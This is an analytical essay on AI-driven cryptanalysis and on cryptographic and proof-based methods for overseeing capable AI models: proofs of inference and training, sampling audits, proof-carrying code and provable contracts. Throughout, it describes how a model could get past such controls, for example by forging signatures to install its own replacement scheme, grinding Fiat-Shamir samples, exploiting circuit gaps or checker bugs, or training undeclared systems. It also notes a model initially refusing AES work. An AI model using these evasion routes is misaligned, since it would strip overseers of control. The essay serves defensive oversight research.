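Cryptographers now face AI systems that do original mathematics. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and OpenAI announced solutions to several well-known open problems. In June, Schneier wrote that "AI isn't advancing cryptography", but by the end of July, in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026), he called new results early but "definitely something to watch".

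The attack on HAWK was the most serious of those results. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found an unused symmetry in its lattice. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small test version, the attack cut the expected effort of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the public disclosure.

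Green noted that the attack contained no fundamentally new mathematics and applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. HAWK resembles SIKE in this respect. The attack suggests that even a system without great mathematical insight could find more attacks by applying known tools persistently.

Results against AES were much weaker. Mythos sped up an attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still needs about 2^89 steps, and the victim would first have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Mythos also found a preliminary attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed 2^86 steps. The extra rounds that designers add as a safety margin therefore do protect ciphers, but an AI system can suddenly remove some of that margin.

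Claude at first refused to work on AES because it considered an improvement impossible, and found one only after a researcher kept telling it to look for something new. An AI system's failure to find an attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists, particularly if the system has a reason not to try.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. The main one describes a method for quantum computers that attacks the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for post-quantum key exchange and signatures. The extra regularity of these lattices keeps the keys small. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking the smallest version of either standard with this method would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.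 Older attacks need far fewer. The new method is more efficient only on lattices far larger than any in use. CIRG expects improvements but doesn't know whether they will ever make it more efficient at practical sizes. It also considers the other findings meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved a still more basic assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999 and concerns how quickly a certain kind of logic puzzle gets harder as it grows. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could hold. If the disproof is right, experts can be wrong about a hardness assumption for decades without anyone being able to exploit the mistake.

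However, the public doesn't know everything that has been found. On 2 December, US security agencies stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but didn't name the systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

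### Whether AI threatens the core mathematics

One argument that cryptography would hold is that machine learning works by finding patterns, and good encryption leaves none. Computational Complexity's *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (2025) offers the tentative theory that neural networks learn by compressing data and can't compress encrypted data because it looks random. *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* makes the same point and adds that AI runs on ordinary computers, which have the same limits whatever program they run.

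*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) weakens this argument by distinguishing between training a network on samples of encrypted data and having an AI system study the algorithm. Even if HAWK's output looked perfectly random, Mythos could still find the symmetry, because Mythos worked from the published design. Ordinary computers have limits, but nobody knows where those limits lie for factoring or lattices.

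A more durable argument, made in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* (Westerbaan, 2023), is that a problem may have no solution much faster than those known, in which case even future AI won't make a difference. This could well be true of AES, but it gives overseers little practical comfort because they can't tell which problems it is true of.

AI Frontiers gives several reasons to expect more attacks. An attack either recovers the key or doesn't, so success is easy to verify and the task is well suited to training AI systems by trial and error. Developers can start with weakened ciphers and gradually make them harder. Few people have worked on these problems, with perhaps a few hundred researchers in any branch of post-quantum cryptography. Green agrees that too few people have studied public-key problems, even RSA, for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. Scott Aaronson,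 a quantum computing researcher, told the news agency AFP that it "would be a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived unscathed (The Standard, *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*).

A subtle attack is much harder to verify than a recovered key. Mythos took about a week to improve the AES attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Overseers who ask AI systems to test their cryptography will face the same delay, and a claim that a scheme is secure is harder to check than an attack.

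The results so far fit Green's distinction between messy ciphers and structured problems. HAWK lost half its strength and structured lattices lost some of their theoretical support, but full AES was not weakened. That is good news for most of the example company's mechanisms. However, the people who found these attacks published them, and a model trying to forge a rule would have no reason to reveal that it could.

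### Hedges and what they cost

The simplest hedge is to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. If a gate requires two signatures, one based on lattices and one on hashes, a forger has to break both schemes. Two computers can likewise combine the results of two key exchanges into a single key. The extra data can be small. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025) gives 2,272 bytes for a lattice key exchange and 64 for one based on elliptic curves, so using both adds less than 3% to the lattice exchange alone. The additional software is a larger drawback because it may contain flaws of its own.

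Some engineers would rather use ML-KEM alone than combine it with an elliptic-curve scheme. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quotes a June 2026 justification that no known attack benefited from the structure of ML-KEM's lattices at the sizes in use. That was still true in December, but by then an attack exploited the structure at larger sizes. Combining the schemes helps less if one discovery can defeat both. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve scheme, and an exceptional mathematician might find separate attacks on each.

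Signatures based only on hashes don't rely on structured problems, but they are much larger. The smallest signature in SLH-DSA, NIST's standard for them, is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The difference is trivial for a gate that receives one new rule a month. A company that separately signed a million log entries a day would have to store almost 8 gigabytes of signatures each day instead of 64 megabytes. It could avoid most of this storage by signing only the root of the log's hash tree.

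CIRG also recommends designing systems so that their owners can replace a broken scheme quickly, but replacement is rarely quick. AI Frontiers cites NIST as saying that new algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use. One reason, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, is that many applications and devices contain their own cryptography and each needs a separate update. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change key exchange in their most important systems, until the end of 2031 to change signatures there, and until 2035 for the rest. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, judged that users of the lattice standards would risk more by rushing to change their keys and making a mistake than by doing nothing for now.

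A replaceable scheme also gives a capable model another way to get past the gate. The gate needs proof that a new scheme comes from the company, usually a signature. If the model can forge signatures under the old scheme, it can install a replacement of its own. To prevent this, the company could reserve a hash-based key for signing replacements, or make an engineer swap the chip by hand. After a replacement, the gate must also stop accepting the old scheme, or the model will keep using it.

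Replacing a broken scheme can't protect data that has already leaked. Someone who copies the encrypted weights today can store them until an attack appears, and spies are widely believed to be collecting encrypted data for this reason. The weights therefore need conservative encryption from the start, such as AES with a 256-bit key. The company would also have to deliver that key by hand, because sending it over a network encrypted with a structured scheme would make the weights only as safe as that scheme.

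## Proofs that a computation was carried out as declared

A regulator can hash the weights on a developer's servers to confirm that they are the ones it tested, but the hash doesn't show which weights produced a particular answer. The regulator could check that by repeating the computation, but only if it had the weights and nearly as much computing power as the developer. Mathematicians have found ways to check a long computation with far less work than repeating it would take. Some work no matter how capable the machine being checked is.

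### Checking a product without recalculating it

Running or training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If tables A and B each have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the usual method needs 10^12 multiplications, because each of the 10^8 numbers in the result combines 10,000 pairs. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, described a much cheaper way to check a claimed result C:

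1. The checker tosses a coin 10,000 times and writes down a list of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by the list, and then A by the outcome, which takes 2 × 10^8 multiplications.
3. It multiplies C by the same list of zeros and ones, which takes another 10^8.
4. If steps 2 and 3 give different results, C is wrong.

The results always match if C is right, and they differ for at least half of all possible lists of coin tosses if C is wrong. Suppose the error is in column 7 of C. Switching the seventh coin toss adds that column to the check or removes it, which changes the difference between the two results. If two lists differ only in the seventh toss, the results can therefore match for at most one of them.

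Twenty rounds with new coin tosses take about 6 × 10^9 multiplications. At a billion multiplications a second, that is 6 seconds, compared with about 17 minutes for the full product. A wrong result passes all 20 rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576. This probability depends only on the coins, so the limit holds even if the prover, the party that supplied the result, is far more intelligent than the checker.

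The guarantee holds only if the prover sends C, or a commitment to it, before the checker tosses the coins. A prover who knew all 20 lists in advance could solve a set of equations to find a false C that passes every round.

### Questions the prover can't prepare for

Freivalds' test still requires the checker to read 300 million numbers for a single matrix multiplication, and a neural network does many such multiplications. An interactive proof reduces this work by letting the checker ask the prover a series of random questions. It must have soundness, meaning that a false claim passes with at most a stated, tiny probability. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that most publicly available provers for large language models rely on an interactive proof called the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992.

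The protocol checks claims about the sum of a very large number of terms. It also works on a tiny example. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula x + 2xy + 3y has the values 0, 3, 1 and 6, which add up to 10. Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11:

1. The checker asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true answer is 4x + 3, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 10. To match its claim, the prover has to send something else, such as 5x + 3.
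2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 28, so the prover now has to defend the claim that the sum over y is 28 when x is 5. The true sum is 23.
3. The checker asks for the formula in y when x is 5. The true answer is 13y + 5, but the prover again needs a false one, such as 18y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 28.
4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 7, for which the prover's formula gives 131. It then puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the original formula, gets 96, and rejects the claim.

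Each false answer forces the prover to give another, until the checker can calculate the correct value itself and catch the error. The prover avoids detection only if the checker picks a random number at which the false formula and the true one agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and the quadratic curves needed for matrix products cross at most twice. A sum of about a trillion terms takes 40 rounds, so if the checker picks each number from 2^61 possible values, the chance that a false claim survives is below 1 in 10^16.

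This argument holds however much computing power or mathematical skill the prover has, because no calculation can reveal a random number that the checker hasn't picked yet. Adi Shamir's 1990 result means that a fast checker can verify which player can force a win in the board game Hex, even on a board so large that working out the answer would take astronomically long. The prover must still be able to work it out.

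To check a neural network's computation, the prover and the checker work through its layers from the output back to the input. Each number in a matrix product is a sum, so the sum-check protocol applies directly. For operations that aren't simple arithmetic, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a published table. At the end of each stage, the checker needs a value that depends on the weights. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the prover must supply that value with evidence that it matches a commitment to the weights.

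### Proofs that fit in a file

An interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. Anyone who reads the exchange later can't tell whether the questions were random or the two sides agreed on them beforehand. A succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, or SNARK, avoids this problem because it is a single short file that anyone can check at any time.

To make such a file, the prover has to generate the checker's questions itself. Most provers do this with the Fiat-Shamir method, which dates from 1986. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the hash as the checker's next random number. Changing an earlier answer changes the hash and therefore the question. The prover also keeps the file small by replacing its huge tables of numbers with commitments.

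Both steps rely on hardness assumptions, which a far better mathematician might overturn. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each part of their system for auditing language models adds to the risk of accepting a false claim. The random questions add less than 1 in 2^209, and the commitments, which assume that a problem on elliptic curves is hard to solve, add about 1 in 2^128. Both risks are negligible today, but a large quantum computer would solve the elliptic-curve problem without changing the risk from the random questions.

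Hash-based commitments would be safer. Xia and colleagues found that switching to them increased the proof for a single block of a language model from about 0.9 megabytes to more than 6. Proving became about a third faster, though the switch also changed the underlying arithmetic. They found no hash-based system that could produce a proof for a whole large language model.

Developers accept the extra assumptions because a file is much more practical. A company can attach one to each answer, and a customer, a court or a foreign regulator can check it years later. Many SNARKs are also zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true. A developer can therefore prove that an answer came from certain weights without showing the weights.

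### Proving which model gave an answer

Inference is the computation that turns a request into an answer. A proof of inference supplies the evidence that the regulator's hash couldn't. The developer commits to the tested weights once, then attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it from that request. If the example company's gate required such a proof with every large payment request, a secretly modified copy of the model couldn't make large payments, because its weights wouldn't match the commitment.

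The main difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. The table uses measurements from *Jolt Atlas* (2026), whose system runs on a laptop, and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) provides the measurements for zkLLM, an older system. Because the hardware and workloads differ, the table shows the scale of the computation required, not which system is best.

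| System | Model size in parameters | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | 250,000 | 14 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| DeepProve | 124 million | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one pass through the model | 2.4 seconds |

The zkLLM proof is only 183 kilobytes long. Checking proofs takes little compute, but the models involved are small. The 124-million-parameter model used with DeepProve is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

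Xia and colleagues found that proving the computation of one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 249 to 341 times as long as running it on the same machine. One reason is that AI chips work fastest with 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, whereas ordinary inference can discard most of them almost immediately.

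A company that answers thousands of customers at once could hardly afford several hundred times as many chips, but the cost and a delay of several minutes might be tolerable for a few payment requests a day.

A start-up called Attestable claims a rate of 53 tokens a second on a single H100 chip for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That would be about 18 times DeepProve's rate with GPT-2, for a model 250 times as large. But the company described its results as "alpha". It hadn't named its proof system or published the total proving time, and in August 2026 outsiders could not repeat the test. If the claim holds up, the objection that proofs take too much computation becomes much weaker for inference.

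### Proving how a model was trained

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check claims about large training runs. The developer would keep a record of each run, including the data and intermediate copies of the weights. AI chips would occasionally store a hash of the weights they held, and inspectors would rerun parts of the recorded training to check whether it produced weights with those hashes. The method needs no elaborate mathematics, but the inspectors have to see the data and weights.

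A cryptographic proof of training would let the developer keep both secret. It is much harder to produce than a proof of inference because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, training takes a long time, each step depends on the one before, and many steps use randomness. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) adds that such a proof doesn't hide the training method, which is often a trade secret.

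Liang and colleagues report that a system called Kaizen needed almost 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Newer systems can handle language models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only for a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that changes a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. Xia and colleagues found that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step with one of these systems, VeriLoRA, took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, one step on 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds to prove and 47 seconds to check.

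The largest run that the compute rule allows without approval takes 10,000 chips just under twelve days. At VeriLoRA's ratios of proving time to training time, proving every step of that run would take the same chips between 160 and 350 years. IFP, a US think tank, calls cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and recommends building verification into chips.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the cost by proving something about the finished model instead of its training:

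1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts medical text or refuses dangerous requests.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions and send them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights achieved the stated score.

The order is essential, as with Freivalds' coin tosses, because it keeps the developer from training the model on the questions. The proving work doesn't depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues estimated a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a test of 512 tokens. They added up separate measurements and estimates for the parts of the model, using artificial data, so a complete proof might take longer.

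A proof of this kind would be useful for licensing a model, but it doesn't show how the developer obtained the weights. A model could pass even if it was trained with twice the permitted computation, or if it behaves well on these questions and badly on others.

### Checking a random sample

Most of the computation needed for proving can be avoided if the overseer checks only part of the work. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide a model's computation into chunks. The prover commits to the numbers passing between all the chunks, then proves only a few chunks, including the first and last. They tested this on Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, limited to eight tokens of text. Proving 5 of its 163 chunks took 1,259 seconds, and checking the proofs took 46 seconds.

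Only three of the five chunks were chosen at random from the 161 in the middle, so a single false chunk there had a 3 in 161 (1.9%) chance of being detected. With 20 random chunks, the chance would be 12.4%. Freivalds' test is much better at catching one wrong number because each list of coin tosses combines about half of the columns into a single check, while a sample covers only a few places.

Repeated audits make up for this if the prover keeps cheating. Lim and Yong calculate that 37 independent audits would have an even chance of catching a false chunk that recurs each time, and 160 would have a 95% chance. Sampling is therefore suited to catching a provider that routinely uses a cheaper model to save money, but it offers little protection against a model that can do serious harm by cheating once, for instance by approving one disastrous transfer.

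The prover also must not influence the sample. If the system derives the sample from the prover's own commitments, as the Fiat-Shamir method does, the prover can make a false set of commitments, see which chunks it would have to prove, and try again until the sample misses the false ones. In Lim and Yong's test on GPT-2, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Falsifying the numbers between two of the model's 25 middle chunks makes both chunks false. Even if the sample covered 20 of the 25, a cheating prover would need 30 attempts on average, which would take less than half a second. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that the auditor accept one set of commitments per request and supply the random choice afterwards.

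Checking training by recomputing a sample takes far less computation than proving it. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that records commitments during training and later reruns random blocks inside trusted hardware. The system slowed training by 11% to 36%, whereas proofs would make it thousands of times slower. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it also needed 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples.

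Suppose an inspector reruns 300 random steps of a training run with 100,000 steps. If the developer misreported 1% of the steps, the inspector would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it misreported only ten steps, the chance would be about 3%. This check may be enough to expose a developer that trained on forbidden data throughout the run, but it would probably miss a few steps with poisoned data.

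Recomputation can give slightly different weights even when done honestly, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. If the inspector accepts small differences, a cheat can hide changes within them. Engineers can remove these differences by forcing different chips to round in the same way, but this requires control over details that chip makers normally don't specify.

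### A false statement with a valid proof

Cryptographers had known for decades that the Fiat-Shamir method could fail, but the only known failures were in protocols designed to make it fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (*How to Prove False Statements*, 2025) found a failure in a standard protocol. They built programs for which they could produce a valid proof of a false result, whichever hash function the system used. They could also rewrite any program so that it behaved identically but let them "prove" any output they chose.

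The protocol they attacked, GKR, chains sum-checks through the layers of a computation. Many systems for proving language model computations use the same design. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) investigates similar limits for another common way of encoding computations. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security, 2025) calls the 2025 examples "highly contrived", but adds that the result rules out any general proof that the Fiat-Shamir method is secure.

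The danger depends on who writes the program, because the attack requires one built for the purpose. A regulator who fixes the model's architecture and the way it is encoded removes most of the opportunity. The example company's model writes software, and if it could also choose which program to prove things about, it would have the freedom the attack requires.

The interactive version of the protocol is immune because the checker supplies its own random numbers. The company and its auditor could use that version, since they don't need to convince anyone else. They would still depend on the assumption behind the commitments.

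Some proof systems, including the one Lim and Yong use, have another secret to protect. Whoever generates the system's public parameters may know a hidden number that can be used to prove false statements. Lim and Yong generated the parameters themselves, which is fine for measuring speed. For real use, many people should generate them together, through a procedure that keeps the secret safe as long as at least one participant destroys their share.

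### Errors in the translation

Before anyone can prove that a computation was carried out correctly, programmers have to translate it into a set of equations called a circuit. The proof then shows that the prover has numbers that satisfy those equations. Suppose a program takes the square root of 9, and the circuit checks only that the answer multiplied by itself is 9. A cheating prover can use −3 instead of 3 and still produce a valid proof, even though the cryptography works as intended, because the circuit lacks an equation that rules out −3.

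Real systems have had larger gaps. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, nothing tied the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after they altered the weights and therefore couldn't establish which model gave an answer. Lim and Yong warn of a subtler problem in their own system, which allows a small range of error in one recurring step. They haven't proved that every value in that range leads to the same answer, and a capable prover could search the range for a value that changes it.

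A language model's circuit contains a great many equations, and a model that is good at finding software flaws might find any that are missing before overseers do. Overseers could use software to check the circuit against a specification, but the specification itself would have to be correct.

The circuit can also accurately describe a different model from the one the developer runs. Developers usually run models with decimal fractions, while Lim and Yong's circuit describes a copy that uses whole numbers. Their first copy of TinyLlama, a small model, rounded too coarsely and produced nonsense, but a proof that this copy ran correctly would still have been valid. After they fixed it, the copy and the original still disagreed on the most likely next token about 15% of the time. A regulator should therefore test the copy that the proofs will cover, and the developer should use that copy to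 serve customers.

A provider can cheat even with an accurate circuit. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's architecture but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller model. The provider can then prove that it ran a model of the advertised size, although hardly any of the computation affected the answer. Committing the provider to weights that someone has already tested prevents this, because the provider can't substitute new ones.

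### Computation that nobody declared

Even a flawless proof covers only the computation that the prover chose to declare. Suppose the example company's model proves that it trained a new system with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is within the compute rule's limit. That proof would still be valid if the model had also used other chips in the same data center to train a second system with 3 × 10^25 operations.

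The weights rule has the same problem. A proof can show that the model answered every customer correctly even while another program copies the weights to a server abroad. The overseer also cannot get a proof that nothing else happened, because these proofs cover relations between numbers, not the activity of machines. Lim and Yong note that even proving every chunk would not show how much physical computation took place.

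The overseer could try to detect undeclared work by subtracting the proven operations from the total the data center's chips could have performed. If the chips could have performed 10^25 operations in twelve days and the proofs account for 9 × 10^24, at most 10^24 remain unexplained. This requires a reliable count of the chips and their speeds, which no proof about a training run can provide. The unexplained share is also often much larger than in this example, because training often uses less than half of a chip's top speed. Even an honest developer would then have more unexplained capacity than declared work, and a dishonest one could use that capacity for an undeclared run as large as the declared one. To rule this out, the overseer would need a record of what each chip did, which only the chip or a device attached to it could supply.

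## Requiring a proof of compliance before a program runs

A valid proof of computation shows that a program ran as declared, but not that anyone should have run it. If the example company's model writes a program that deletes the payment log, the proof would confirm only that the program deleted the log as declared. Before a program starts, an overseer can ask for a different kind of proof, which shows that no input could make the program break a given rule.

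### Proofs that travel with the code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called this method proof-carrying code. They wanted to let applications install small programs in an operating system's kernel, where they run fastest. A faulty program there can crash the machine or take it over. The standard protection was to check each step as the program ran, which made it slow. They proposed this procedure instead:

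1. The kernel's designers publish a specification, such as which parts of memory a program may read or change, and the rules of logic that a proof may use.
2. The program's author sends the program together with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The kernel works out from the program itself which statement must be true for the program to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that every line of the proof follows from the rules and that the last line is that statement.
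5. If the proof passes, the kernel runs the program without checking its steps. If not, the kernel refuses it.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a tag and a number for each user, and a user's program may change the number only if the tag isn't zero. They wrote a seven-instruction program that adds one to the number if the tag isn't zero. The kernel derives a condition from each instruction that uses memory. These conditions are that the program must be allowed to read the tag and the number, and to change the number whenever the tag isn't zero. The proof shows that the specification guarantees these conditions.

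One line of the proof states that adding 8 to a memory address and then subtracting 8 gives the original address. This needs a proof because a processor's numbers wrap around to zero when they get too large, so the rule holds only for numbers that fit in the processor's fixed number of bits. If the designers had used ordinary arithmetic instead, the checker might have accepted proofs that were wrong for the real processor.

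The checker was about five pages of code and needed 1.4 milliseconds for this proof. Necula and Lee also wrote four programs that select network packets, and checking each proof took at most 2.4 milliseconds. The programs ran about ten times as fast as the standard kind. One of them had to process 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on their university's network, to make up for the time spent on its proof.

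The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the program. If someone changes the program on its way to the kernel, the kernel will usually derive a different statement, which the old proof doesn't prove. An attacker could replace both the program and the proof, but the kernel would accept the replacements only if the new program also met the specification.

A more intelligent author can't get a bad proof past the checker, because the checker tests only whether each line follows from the rules. Intelligence does help with finding proofs, which is the hard part. Necula and Lee called their proof-finding software a toy, and a programmer sometimes had to add basic facts about arithmetic to it. A far more capable author could prove the safety of fast, strange programs that no human reviewer could follow. Because of the halting problem, no rulebook can clear every safe program. If the author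 can't prove that a program is safe, the kernel refuses it, and the author has to write another.

An intelligent author can still choose among the programs that meet the specification. For example, a packet program that obeys every rule about memory could discard all messages from the company's auditor.

### The checker inside Linux

The Linux kernel uses a weaker form of this method for eBPF programs, which administrators install to filter traffic or measure performance. These programs come without a proof, so the kernel's checker has to establish safety by itself. Oracle's *Notes on BPF (5)* describes how the checker examines each instruction in turn along every possible path. According to Linux kernel documentation, it also tracks the range of values that each of the program's temporary storage locations could hold.

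A variable's range is easy to compute but leaves out how the variable relates to others. Suppose x is a number from 0 to 10, y is 10 − x, and the program looks up entry x + y in a table whose last entry is number 10. The lookup is safe because the sum is always 10. A checker that tracks only the ranges of x and y calculates that the sum could be 20, so it rejects the program. The author then has to rewrite a safe program in a form the checker can verify.

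The checker can also accept an unsafe program. In 2020, a contestant in a hacking competition used an error in the checker's range tracking to gain full control of a Linux computer. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had comprehensively verified that the checker's guarantees hold. The checker supports many features, and its code changes with every release. Researchers had proved some parts correct, including much of its range arithmetic.

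Two recent projects add proofs to eBPF. In one, when the checker can't rule out a dangerous case, it pauses and requests a proof from a program outside the kernel that the case is impossible. The kernel then checks the proof. This lets Linux accept more safe programs without trusting the software that finds the proofs.

A kernel that requires proofs must still trust the software that checks them. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the kernel's proof checker. For some kinds of proof step, the checker read the premises but accepted whatever conclusion the proof's author had supplied. The paper also shows that an attacker could use the bugs to forge a proof and get an unsafe program accepted.

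Long-established software has such errors too. The developers of Coq, a proof system, reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug in it per year. No AI system can prove a falsehood in sound logic, but it might find a flaw that makes a checker accept a false proof. Overseers can reduce this risk by requiring each proof to pass several small checkers written by different people, because a forged proof would then have to exploit a flaw in each of them.

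### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code from operating systems to any machine through which an AI system could do serious damage. Their proposal has four layers:

1. Compliant code carries a proof that it meets its specification.
2. Compliant hardware, such as an AI chip, a drone or a DNA synthesizer, refuses to run any other code.
3. Provable contracts set the conditions for particular actions. Before it acts, the hardware checks the required signatures and proofs.
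4. Meta-contracts restrict how anyone can create or change the other contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

The fourth layer could prevent some mistakes that signatures alone would allow. Suppose three of the company's five key holders sign a new spending rule that allows $10,000 a day for each recipient, without noticing that the total is now unlimited. A meta-contract could also require a proof that no permitted series of payments exceeds $20,000 in a day. Nobody could prove this for the new rule, because payments to three recipients could reach $30,000. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest meta-contract might encode basic human values, but they don't explain how to write it.

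They argue that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible, and that a compliant chip could no more run forbidden code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. This comparison goes too far because a proof, unlike a law of physics, applies to a description of the chip rather than the chip itself. *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro's 2025 restatement of the proposal, mentions an attack called Rowhammer that exploits the difference between the two. In some memory chips, accessing the same cells over and over can change data stored nearby. A proof that treats memory cells as independent would rule this out, but it happens anyway. Omohundro's solution is to require a proof that programs never access memory in the dangerous patterns, which works only for patterns that someone has already discovered.

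Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only reliable protection against a capable adversary. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so if no proof of its safety exists, some sequence of steps must make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find that sequence. This is true in principle, but a proof that exists may be too long for anyone to write. A device with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, far too many to examine one by one. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to design systems with short safety proofs than to distrust every system without a proof.

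Under the proposal, AI systems may write the code and the proofs but not the proof checker, and people keep control of the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the powerful programs in use would not be neural networks, because their inner workings are too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and other software would translate what it had learned into ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. Software turned its method into a short Python program, which the researchers proved worked for all numbers. He called this a toy example, and nobody has done anything close to it for a large language model.

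Another version, central to Omohundro's restatement, leaves the network as it is. The AI system proposes an action and attaches a proof that the action meets the contract. The contract carries out the action only if the proof passes, so nobody has to understand how or why the system chose it.

A counter already does this job for the example company's payments, so a proof would add nothing. Proofs are more useful for the programs the model writes. A training program might come with a proof that it takes at most one million steps of 8 × 10^18 operations each. The gate could then verify before the program started that the run would stay below the compute rule's limit, whereas a counter might have to stop it after weeks of work. Another proof could show that a program never reads the part of memory that holds the weights.

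### Adding a model of the world

These rules concern only what happens inside a computer. A proof can show that the software controlling a dam never opens the gates more than 40%, but not that the town downstream will stay dry, which also depends on the river. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore combine three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
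- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be weaker than a yes or no. For example, the verifier might prove that the chance of a flood is at most one in a million per year, or it might estimate that chance, with more computation making the estimate more reliable. World models can vary in quality, from a neural network that nobody understands to a model derived from the laws of physics.

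Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in a world model weaken a safety guarantee. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe in the model is at least 90% likely to stay safe for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to about 37%. The actual chance could be higher, since an error in the model need not lead to harm, but a strong guarantee for a long plan requires an extremely accurate model.

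The world model can set limits on what might happen instead of predicting it exactly. For example, it can assume that a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to three meters per second, and the verifier can then require a car to be safe whatever the pedestrian does within that limit. This avoids having to predict human decisions, but the car will have to drive slowly near every sidewalk, and the guarantee no longer applies if the pedestrian runs faster than the limit.

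An AI system could learn a world model from data, but a model that predicts well isn't necessarily safe to rely on. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) explains that errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models that verification software can analyze. The paper cites partial successes, including models whose errors researchers can measure, but it is mainly a plan for future research.

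### Arguments over the gap between proof and world

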